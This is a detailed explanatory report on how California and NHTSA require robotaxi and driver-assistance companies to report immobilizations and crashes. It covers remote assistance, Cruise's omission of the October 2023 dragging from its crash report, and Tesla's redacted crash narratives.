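The share could be somewhat higher, since 63 is a minimum, or lower if some of those cars stood outside a traffic lane. In most of the other stops, the car presumably drove on once a remote assistant replied or the way cleared. Under the definition, such a car was able to continue and so did not count as immobilized, however long it waited. Even the car that delayed the ambulance would count only if someone had to retrieve or drive it. The California State Assembly nonetheless gives the power cut as an example of immobilization.

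Two pieces of wording add to the uncertainty. In commercial service, a company reports immobilizations "after receipt of notice", but the rule does not specify who must give notice or whether an alert from the car itself is enough. A robotaxi company can monitor its whole fleet live, so it would have a weak excuse for not knowing, but it could still argue that it had not received notice. The list of ways a car may have left the lane also includes a command from a remote assistant, yet a car that moves on such a command seems not to have been immobilized, since nobody retrieved or drove it. Companies could differ on whether to report these cases, each with some support in the text.

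Counting every stop longer than two minutes would avoid most of these arguments, because stops can be timed. The count would include some harmless waiting, but it would also have recorded the scale of the December failure.

### Driving and advising

The difference between a remote driver and a remote assistant affects what a company has to report. Under the rules, a remote driver does part or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant only advises the car or gives it a new goal.

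Remote drivers need a state permit and a clean enough driving record. The California DMV proposed permits for remote assistants too, but dropped them after companies objected that assistants do not drive. The DMV also says that assistants change jobs often, so individual permits would be a burden. Assistants still need training and a driver's licence, which can be foreign.

Some assistance is hard to distinguish from driving. The rules exclude choosing "destinations and waypoints" from their definition of driving, and they set no minimum distance between waypoints. An assistant who marks a single point beyond a blocked junction is clearly giving advice, but one who marks a point every two metres around a parked truck is close to steering the car. The DMV could argue that the second assistant is planning manoeuvres, which counts as driving, but it would first have to learn how the assistant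 had guided the car.

None of the regular reports gives the number of times an assistant helped. If a company hires more assistants and they answer faster, its immobilizations should fall even if the software has not improved. Other road users would benefit, since fewer cars would block the street. But a regulator could mistake this drop for greater autonomy.

### What companies would not tell Senator Markey

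In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, records that all seven refused to answer but does not include their reasons. Frequency alone could mislead in the same way as disengagement counts, but that is a reason to publish the figure with an explanation of what the staff did, rather than to withhold it.

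The companies were more open about some of the other 13 questions. About half of Waymo's remote assistants are overseas, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driver's licence, not a US one. It put the average communication delay at 150 milliseconds for domestic staff and 250 for overseas staff. A car at 30 mph travels about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250. The difference matters little when the car is stopped at a dark signal but could matter a good deal when it is moving. Tesla said its remote staff can also drive its cars, at up to 10 mph. Neither Tesla nor Aurora gave a figure for delay.

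All the companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report cites a counterexample investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Remote assistance is meant to keep cars moving, but this car should have stayed where it was. In California's commercial service, such an event would fit none of the regular counts if the car did not crash or get stuck.

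### Reactions and first use

The final rules include much of what the companies asked for, such as ending disengagement reports and requiring immobilization reports only for driverless cars. The companies must still file more than before, and the law firm Covington notes that the new duties overlap with federal ones. The Teamsters union in California has threatened to challenge the rules in court.

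San Francisco officials complained about robotaxis at a hearing in March, before the DMV adopted the rules. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said its responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo apologized for the disruption and agreed that the city's responders were moving too many cars. But it declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car. The new reports will include how long a stop lasted if it qualifies as an immobilization, but not the number of remote operators per car.

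The DMV does not appear to have published any data under the new rules by early December 2026. Most testing reports became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect, which was late August if the 120 days began on the day of approval. California DMV (2026) told companies that the first immobilization report for commercial service would cover the first full calendar quarter after the effective date, which was July to September on the same assumption.

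The department has already used its new power to restrict a permit without suspending it. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo described the incidents as "encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

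A robotaxi in commercial service that drives through a construction zone without crashing or getting stuck triggers none of the regular reports. The DMV can still demand information after a credible complaint or a post on social media, and since July 2026 police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law. But if an officer stops the car, the rules leave it to the company to pass the notice to the DMV.

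## The federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles

California takes its crash definitions and deadlines from an order first issued in June 2021 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls. The order requires carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes on public roads nationwide, in commercial service as well as in testing. It also covers level 2 driver assistance, so it includes the customer-owned Teslas that California's disengagement reports left out.

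NHTSA already collected general "early warning" reports from manufacturers, but they were little help with automation. Manufacturers filed them quarterly and had to report a death only if someone had claimed a defect was involved. The reports did not identify which vehicles had automation, as NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains.

### Three amendments

NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) under an existing power to demand reports from companies, so it did not have to write a regulation first. The agency served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and an amendment in August 2021 moved the reports to an online portal but changed little else. The second amendment, which took effect in May 2023, added a five-day deadline for less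 serious crashes and revised the definition of an "engaged" system, as Walters and Watkins explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023).

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has applied since June 16, 2025, and mostly requires less of companies. They now have five days, instead of one, to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA gave several reasons for the change. Its own staff often did not follow up for several days, companies had to keep people on call at weekends, and most companies contacted the agency directly after a noteworthy crash anyway. The last reason is the weakest, because the deadline is needed for the companies that would not contact the agency on their own.

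NHTSA also stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, so, unlike California, it can't tell whether a company that files no report had no crashes that month or failed to report them.

### What makes a crash reportable

The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A reporting company's vehicle is involved, even if it touches nothing, when its steering, braking or other behaviour contributed to another vehicle's impact, or when somebody alleges that it did. For example, if a robotaxi swings into the next lane and a van swerves to avoid it and hits a parked car, the robotaxi is involved in that crash. If the van's air bag goes off, the robotaxi company has five days to report the crash.

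The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice means information from any source and in any form, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified the information or disagrees with it. If a pedestrian tells Waymo that one of its cars knocked her over, Waymo must report the allegation even if it doubts her. Companies therefore have much less discretion over what to report than they had with disengagements.

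The system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on during that time counts too.

A crash in Fremont, California, shows why the order covers the seconds before an impact. In October 2021, the driving system of a test car from the robotaxi developer Pony.ai shut itself down. Less than 2.5 seconds later, the car hit the central divider and a road sign, injuring nobody. If the order had covered only systems that were on at the moment of impact, Pony.ai would not have had to report the crash, even though the shutdown was what had gone wrong. NHTSA told Pony.ai that it believed the software had a safety defect, and in March 2022 the company recalled the software in the three cars that used it.

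The order's reporting window is 30 seconds, although 2.5 seconds would have been enough to cover the Pony.ai crash. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA defends the longer window on the grounds that handovers take time and drivers may be confused about whether the system is on. But the window also covers crashes unrelated to automation. For example, a driver might switch the system off, drive for 25 seconds and then run a red light into another car. A report therefore shows that the system was on shortly before a crash, not that it caused the crash.

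### Deadlines and the $1,000 threshold

The outcome of the crash and the type of system determine the deadline.

| Outcome of the crash | ADS (levels 3 to 5) | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| An air bag deploys in any vehicle | 5 days | 5 days |
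| Any vehicle needs towing | 5 days | None, unless a row above applies |
| Other crash with over $1,000 of property damage | Monthly | None |
| Other crash with $1,000 of damage or less | Monthly, if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something | None |

Monthly reports and updates to five-day reports are due by the 15th of the following month. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

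The last row of the table was new in 2025. Until then, companies had to report every ADS crash, however small. A company must still report a crash if its robotaxi backs into a post and does $300 of damage, because no other vehicle was involved. It no longer has to report one if another car taps its stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage. NHTSA wanted to filter out crashes like the second, from which it seldom learns anything about the robotaxi.

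The filter also removes some crashes that may reveal a defect in the automated driving system. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for no reason and a van hits it from behind, causing $800 of damage. The company doesn't have to report the crash because the van struck the robotaxi, even though the braking may be a defect. This exemption matters because rear-end crashes have been the most common type in California's reports. California now uses the federal definitions, so such a crash could be missing from the state's files too.

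An injury does not always make a crash reportable either. If the robotaxi's passenger goes home with a sore neck and never visits a hospital, the order still does not require a report of the $800 crash.

### What NHTSA did with the reports

NHTSA has used the reports mainly to find defects. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a level 2 system, after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. Four reports were enough because the crashes happened in similar conditions, which NHTSA could see without a crash rate.

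An investigation of Waymo began in May 2024 with 22 incidents, some of which had been reported under the order. Waymo's cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, or had seemed to break traffic laws. In May 2025 the company recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because of the collisions with gates and similar barriers. Most of these collisions were minor, and an order limited to injuries would not have covered them.

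Other problems came to light without a crash. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told companies to fix another problem, robotaxis blocking fire engines. The order does not require companies to report any of these events unless they lead to a crash.

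The reports' overall contribution is hard to judge. NHTSA wrote in its 2026 renewal request that reports on level 2 systems had informed "numerous" investigations, but it did not say how many.

### What the published data obscure

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as data files on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, where it is unusually open about their weaknesses. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, so the files give crash counts but not the information needed to calculate crash rates. The mileage has to come from another source, as it has in research on Waymo.

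Differences in telemetry, the data that a car sends back to its maker, are harder to correct for. Suppose two makers each have 100 reportable crashes among their cars. The first maker receives an alert whenever an air bag deploys, and learns of 90 of them. The second relies on customer complaints and learns of 30. Both have followed the order, yet the first appears to have three times as many crashes. NHTSA warns of this effect, and mileage figures would not remove it.

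A manufacturer can learn of a fatal crash weeks after it happens. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's level 2 system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the investigators contacted it. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed that collection to transmit information about crashes.

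The order therefore gives manufacturers little reason to learn more about crashes. A manufacturer with better telemetry has to file more reports, which makes its record look worse. This affects robotaxi operators less because they monitor their own fleets. Most level 2 cars, however, belong to private owners, as most household robots will.

Under earlier versions of the order, some companies also reported level 2 systems as ADS or ADS as level 2, and NHTSA was still working with them on corrections in 2026. This error can leave crashes unreported, because a company that mistakes its ADS for a level 2 system will not report a crash that ends only in a tow or a dented door. In other reports, the company answers "Unknown, see Narrative" when asked which system was engaged. NHTSA leaves these reports out of its charts and puts them in a separate file.

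The public may not be able to read a report's narrative, because a company can claim that it contains confidential business information. Companies can make the same claim about the software version and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, the conditions the system is built for. NHTSA tells companies to mark only the specific words that need protection, but once a company has properly filed a claim, NHTSA withholds the material until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is justified. Tesla has used this option extensively. Information can also be missing from the report itself, as when Cruise left out the worst moments of one crash.

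NHTSA also removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number to protect privacy. This makes it harder for outsiders to match a report with a police file or news story.

### The 2026 debate

In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order's reporting requirement for another three years. It received 14 comments, four of them from the same person. Most supported the renewal, but many also asked for changes. NHTSA published its replies in May and made no changes.

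The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, asked for standardized reporting of miles traveled. NHTSA replied that the order is an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and is not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency said that adding mileage would change the program's focus and increase the reporting burden, and that it can request mileage when it investigates a particular company.

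This is a fair description of how NHTSA used the four Tesla reports. But the agency also says on its website that it uses the data to understand emerging crash trends, and for that it needs to know how many miles the vehicles drove. If a company's reports double in a year, NHTSA can't tell whether anything is wrong without knowing whether its mileage doubled too. For robotaxis, the objection about burden is weaker than it was, since companies with California permits now have to count their miles for the state.

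NHTSA addressed near misses in one sentence, writing that reports of events without an impact would increase the burden. It did not mention that near misses are also difficult to define. California's hard-braking reports avoid that difficulty, but they omit near misses in which the car fails to brake.

Robo Shepherd and The Box Commons were among the commenters who suggested independent or additional verification. NHTSA answered that requirements such as real-time checks by third parties were outside the scope of a reporting order, and that verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. The agency already compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Auditing a sample of reports some months after filing would avoid the delay, though it would still cost money. The outside sources NHTSA relies on exist because road crashes tend to have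 witnesses and often bring the police.

Consumer Reports objected most strongly to the withheld narratives. It accepted that some technical details may be trade secrets but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. Others, including the transport departments of Virginia and Texas, raised public access to the data or the difficulty of verifying them. NHTSA replied that federal law forbids it from releasing confidential material, even to state governments, and that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential.

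Consumer Reports also wanted manufacturers that can receive data from their cars to have a duty to find and report crashes. NHTSA answered that "notice" already includes information from any source, not just telemetry. This does not address the objection, because the definition does not require a company to look for crashes. In San Antonio, the problem was that no information had reached Ford from any source.

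State agencies were unhappy with the $1,000 threshold. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) supported the renewal but argued that small crashes can reveal a pattern before a serious crash happens. A system that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may be defective even if the other driver was at fault. Any ADS crash with damage above $1,000 is reportable, whoever hit whom, but AAMVA mistakenly thought such crashes were reportable only if the ADS vehicle was alone or did the striking. Its argument still applies to crashes below the threshold, such as when a van runs into a robotaxi that braked needlessly. NHTSA replied that, after thousands of reports, it had found "fender bender" incidents less likely to be useful.

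The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most vehicles sold in the United States, asked for five business days to file reports instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused, noting that companies can file early to avoid a weekend and add details later. It also rejected a commenter's proposal to drop level 2 systems from the order.

### What the reports cost

NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, of which 9,129 are first reports and 445 are updates. It estimates that each report takes two hours of work, with one hour from an engineer and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager.

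9,574 reports × 2 hours = 19,148 hours

NHTSA's own total is 19,208 hours, slightly higher because it rounds the number of reports per company and adds two hours for setting up new accounts. At an average labour cost of $126.29 an hour, the reports cost the industry about $2.4 million a year. That averages about $22,000 for each of the 110 companies NHTSA expects the order to cover, although a large robotaxi operator will pay far more than a small developer with no crashes. NHTSA estimates that screening the reports costs it about $708,000, not including any investigations.

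These figures are rough. The Alliance and the Texas transport department both questioned the burden estimates. NHTSA's statement allows two hours per report, but it includes a notice for the form itself that gives about 30 minutes. The statement also puts the previous burden at 31,319 hours, which implies a cut of about 12,100 hours, but elsewhere gives the cut as 30,220.5 hours. NHTSA counts only labour, leaving out what companies spend on the telemetry that alerts them to crashes.

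Even so, the estimate gives a sense of what mileage reports might cost. If each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report ADS crashes spent two hours a month on a mileage report, the additional work would be:

67 × 12 × 2 = 1,608 hours

That would add about 8% to the total, or roughly $200,000 a year. The cost could be higher for a company that does not already record its miles in a usable form. Level 2 systems in customers' cars would also be harder to cover.

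### Renewal and the planned permanent rule

The third amendment runs for three years from April 24, 2025, so the order remains in force until April 2028. Its approval for collecting information is less certain. Federal agencies need permission from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, to collect this kind of information, and OMB last granted it on March 6, 2023, for three years. NHTSA applied for a reinstatement in May 2026, and no decision appears to have been published by early December.

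Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid OMB number. If the approval did lapse, a company facing a penalty for a report it missed during that period might cite the lapse as a defence. Companies seem to have kept reporting, since NHTSA's published files continue past March to the middle of May 2026.

NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The law firm Sidley reported that the agency's spring 2025 agenda included a proposal that would largely keep the order's content and might widen its scope. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, from the law firm Honigman, gave November as the expected date for a proposal, at a time when the order was still due to expire in April 2026. In May 2026 NHTSA still described the regulation as planned, and it does not appear to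 have published a proposal by early December. Separate requirements for how automated vehicles must behave on the road are also at an early stage. Morrison told Bloomberg in July that he aims to finish those before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

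## What Cruise and Tesla left out of their crash reports

The federal order depends on companies to describe their own crashes. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise filed a description that left out that its car had dragged a woman along the street. Tesla sent NHTSA a description of each of its robotaxi crashes from July 2025 onward but marked them all confidential, so the public could not read them until May 2026.

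### The collision in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman walked into a crosswalk in central San Francisco against the signal. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, and its driver fled. A driverless Cruise car in that lane braked but ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise later explained that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact. It therefore tried to pull out of traffic, which is sensible after a side impact but not when someone is under the car. The software allowed it to travel up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to stop, and it stopped after 20 feet only because it detected interference with a tyre.

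Most of what is known about the following weeks comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired to review Cruise's dealings with officials. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). It shows that Cruise staff knew about the dragging before they briefed any authority. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked it out from the car's data and posted it in an internal channel at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 people attended the 6 a.m. meeting where it was discussed.

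### What Cruise showed to whom

Cruise planned to play officials a video on October 3 and then wait for questions. Staff told the law firm that "the video speaks for itself". The 45-second video came from the car's nine cameras and included the dragging.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or said on October 3 | When Cruise provided the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Video call; the video failed before the dragging | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
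| California DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Video shown at a meeting; the two sides dispute how much | October 13 |
| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m. | Phone call without video | October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, played several times | Shown at the meeting |
| Reporters | A clip ending at the impact | Never |

Before the call with NHTSA, a deputy general counsel at Cruise told colleagues that the car's second movement was the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer about it. But the video kept cutting out, nobody at NHTSA knew to ask about the movement, and Cruise did not bring it up.

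The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended remember playing the whole video, but one agrees with the DMV. A forensic check of Wood's computer could not establish which account was right. Either way, nobody from Cruise told the DMV that the car had dragged a woman. Two participants recall Wood mentioning a "minimal risk condition", the low-risk state a self-driving car enters when something goes wrong. Even an expert would not have understood from the term that someone was under the car.

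The city officials saw the video without interruptions. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise confirmed that it was. Cruise's head of government affairs had been wary of them and had complained that one transport official was "only capable of looking for fault on us".

Cruise's treatment of reporters was more clearly deliberate. Overnight, before most staff knew about the dragging, its press team drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. At 6:45 a.m., senior leaders discussed correcting the company's public account and decided against it. Staff kept giving reporters the false statement into the afternoon, and several outlets published it.

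### The written reports

At 2:37 p.m. on October 3, about an hour after sending NHTSA the video, Cruise filed the report that the federal order then required within one day. The form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's narrative ended with the collision.

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the draft. He sent it for approval to a group that included two lawyers who had attended the NHTSA call and knew that the car had moved again. The reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and removed a line about damage to the car, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

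Cruise had to file an update ten days after the crash. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal thought he meant there was no news of any kind and reported that there were no updates. The law firm dates this report to October 10, while NHTSA dates it to October 11. Cruise first described the second movement in writing to NHTSA in its recall report of November 2. It corrected the crash report a day later, after GM urged it to.

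Some Cruise staff believed the order required them only to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. The wording of the form contradicts this. The five days companies now have to file a first report would not have helped either, because Cruise had the essential fact within seven hours.

The DMV's first written account of the crash was a summary that Cruise's head of government affairs emailed to the department's director at 8:28 a.m. on October 3. It did not mention the dragging. Cruise did not file a state crash report with a narrative, because it understood California's form to apply only to cars under a testing permit, and this car was in commercial service. The state's 2026 rules close that gap by requiring companies to submit their federal reports, but Cruise's federal report also left out the dragging.

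### How the dragging came to light

NHTSA learned of the dragging by watching its copy of the video. It had asked for the copy before the call and sent an upload link as the call ended. The DMV had only a screen-share, which left no record of what its staff had seen.

The public learned of the dragging on October 6 from Forbes. Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, had told the magazine that the car dragged the woman 20 feet. The law firm does not identify Peskin's source, but city officials had watched the full video three days earlier, so he may well have heard it from them. Forbes had asked Cruise about the claim before publishing, and Cruise chose not to respond.

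The DMV says it heard about the dragging from another government agency. On October 10 it asked Cruise for the nine-camera video. At a meeting on October 13, Cruise instead showed a longer recording from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the movement best. DMV staff objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day.

A Cruise contractor had also photographed a trail of blood on the road, and a Cruise engineer noticed that an outsider could work out the dragging by comparing the point of impact with a bystander's video of where the car ended up. Because the crash happened on a public street, the omission might have come out even without the car's cameras.

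### Penalties and the question of intent

On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Its reasons included the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement. Cruise paused driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and GM later stopped funding it.

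Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million fine under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on September 26, 2024. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The October crash was therefore not the only one Cruise had described incompletely, though Cruise did the review itself. The consent order also required Cruise to report every 90 days for two years on its software updates, known traffic violations and mileage by zip code. NHTSA's general order requires none of these regular reports.

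In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a further $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, and Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The CPUC had opened its own case, which Cruise offered to settle for $75,000.

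The criminal admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. But it was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, also pointed out that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Some of the evidence the firm collected is unflattering, including second-hand accounts that an employee said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting.

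However, a company may admit to a charge to avoid a trial, and in their statement the prosecutors did not name any individual who meant to deceive. Cruise had also sent NHTSA the video before it filed the false report, which makes it less likely that the company was trying to hide the dragging from the agency. The evidence that Cruise meant to deceive is stronger for its statements to the press than for those to NHTSA.

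### Tesla's blacked-out narratives

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. It reported its crashes to NHTSA but claimed every narrative as confidential business information, so the public files contained only a standard notice in place of each description. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* notes that no other company reporting ADS crashes withheld all its narratives.

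The public could still count the crashes. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gave the total in February, but readers could not tell how many of the 14 had anything to do with Tesla's software. In May 2026 Tesla refiled its reports without the confidentiality claim, revealing what had happened in 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026.

Some of the narratives reverse the impression that the other fields give.

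| Crash | What a reader might have assumed | What the narrative added |
|---|---|---|
| Metal fence, 8 mph, minor injury (July 2025) | The software drove into a fence | The software had stopped, and a remote operator drove over a curb into the fence |
| Construction barricade, 9 mph (January 2026) | The software failed to see a barricade | A remote operator drove into it |
| Cyclist, 0 mph (September 2025) | The car may have endangered a cyclist | A pedicab clipped the mirror of a car waiting at a red light |
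| Curb, 17 mph (December 2025) | The software misjudged a curb | Uneven pavement had punctured a tyre, and the car was pulling over |

In six of the 17 crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In a seventh, an SUV rear-ended one creeping forward at 2 mph, and the safety monitor later sought medical care. A careful reader could have guessed some of this from the speed field, but a speed of zero does not show whether the car had been waiting at a red light or had just braked for no reason.

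In five cases, the software drove into something stationary: a chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a curb and a parked tow truck. Electrek concludes that most of the crashes were not the software's fault. The seven crashes above, plus one where a car reversed into a Tesla and one where a dog ran into the road, make nine out of 17, a bare majority. Electrek's conclusion also relies on Tesla's own descriptions.

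### Crashes under remote driving

In both remote-driving crashes, a remote operator took control after the robotaxi had stopped and the safety monitor had asked for help. In the July 2025 crash, the operator sped up and drove the car "up the curb", in the words of a narrative quoted in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Both cars were travelling just below the 10 mph limit that Tesla had described to Senator Markey. The limit probably reduced the damage, but one crash still injured someone.

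Without the narratives, a reader would have blamed the software for steering that a person had done, and would not have known that the software had got stuck and needed a person's help. An engineer trying to prevent the next crash would need to know both who was steering and why a person had to step in.

A later crash, in Houston in May 2026, was the first that Tesla coded as remote operation. A car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help getting out. It went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in the field for who was operating the car. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* found that in all its other ADS reports, Tesla had either left this field blank or listed someone in the car.

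The two Austin crashes show why this field needs a clear definition. A safety monitor was in the car each time, so listing an operator inside the vehicle could have seemed accurate even though somebody elsewhere was driving. The field would be more useful if it recorded who was controlling the car's movements at impact. Tesla's Houston narrative is also unclear about this, because it describes the system as "being supported remotely" and calls the person a "remote assistance operator", which sounds more like advice than driving.

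Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so three crashes do not show that remote driving is dangerous. Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is because companies file these reports only after a crash. Waymo told Markey that its staff do not drive its cars remotely. It has a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 mph with the steering held at fixed angles, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

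The narratives in the newer reports also let outsiders spot patterns and inconsistencies. In May 2026, a Tesla in Dallas turned into a parking lot and hit a thin metal chain. A Tesla in Austin had a similar crash eight months earlier. The two crashes may point to a weakness in detecting chains, which readers could not have noticed if both narratives had been blacked out. According to the narrative in a June report, a Tesla had stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but a separate field lists the Tesla as "Backing", so one of the two entries must be wrong or incomplete.

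### Driver assistance is still hidden

Tesla still withholds nearly all its narratives for level 2 driver assistance, which is involved in far more crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found nearly 4,000 level 2 crash reports from Tesla in NHTSA's files, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla had blacked out 99.9% of the narratives, which would leave about four that the public can read. It also withheld the software version and whether the car was inside its approved operating area on virtually all the reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none of their narratives.

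Tesla's large share of the reports does not mean its cars are more dangerous than others. Lambert believes Tesla's systems cover more miles than any competitor's, and its cars also send back more crash data than many others. Readable narratives would at least help separate the crashes the system may have caused from those it had no part in.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025. One Tesla had stopped in the centre lane of a Florida freeway, and the other had stopped on a freeway in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports that driver assistance was engaged and gave the cars' speed as 0 mph. That speed suggested that the robotaxis at red lights were not to blame, but on a freeway the stop itself may have been the failure. The public part of the reports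 does not show whether the software stopped the car or the driver braked.

Journalists at Electrek identified these crashes by matching the city, vehicle and time in NHTSA's files with local news and police accounts. The method works best for fatal crashes, because minor ones seldom make the news. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November.

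### Tesla's case for secrecy

Tesla argues that publishing its crash data would help its competitors. In the Washington Post's lawsuit to obtain crash records, Tesla told the court that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reports. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter to NHTSA about data on 22 reported incidents, warns of "substantial competitive harm" because the material reveals what its software can do, what data its cars record and how the company investigates incidents.

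The argument is reasonable for detailed logs, because a competitor could learn from them which signals Tesla collects and how its software responds. It is much weaker for a one-sentence description of a truck running into a Tesla at a stop sign.

Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge nevertheless found that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions qualify as confidential. The judge was not persuaded that releasing the operating-area data would cause harm. Tesla published its robotaxi narratives about a month after the ruling.

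The main reply to Tesla is that Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility all publish detailed narratives of their robotaxi crashes and still compete with one another. Disclosure may still hurt them, and a company that is behind may have more to lose from comparison. But the software can injure passengers and other road users, so they also have an interest in assessing how well it works. Tesla's robotaxi narratives made the company look better than the bare crash count had, so secrecy may have hurt it too.

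### Why the two failures need different remedies

Cruise's report itself left out the dragging. NHTSA found out because it had a recording that didn't depend on how Cruise described the crash. A rule could require companies to file such a recording with the report after a serious injury, and to answer whether the machine moved after touching a person. Cruise's paralegal could not have answered that question without asking somebody who had seen the video.

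The public would not have learned more about Tesla's crashes under either requirement, because NHTSA already had Tesla's narratives. The remedy is to limit what a company may withhold from the public. A regulator could keep software details secret and still publish whether the robot was moving, who was controlling it and what it hit. In the United States this may require a change in the law, since the Washington Post ruling treats whole narratives as confidential.

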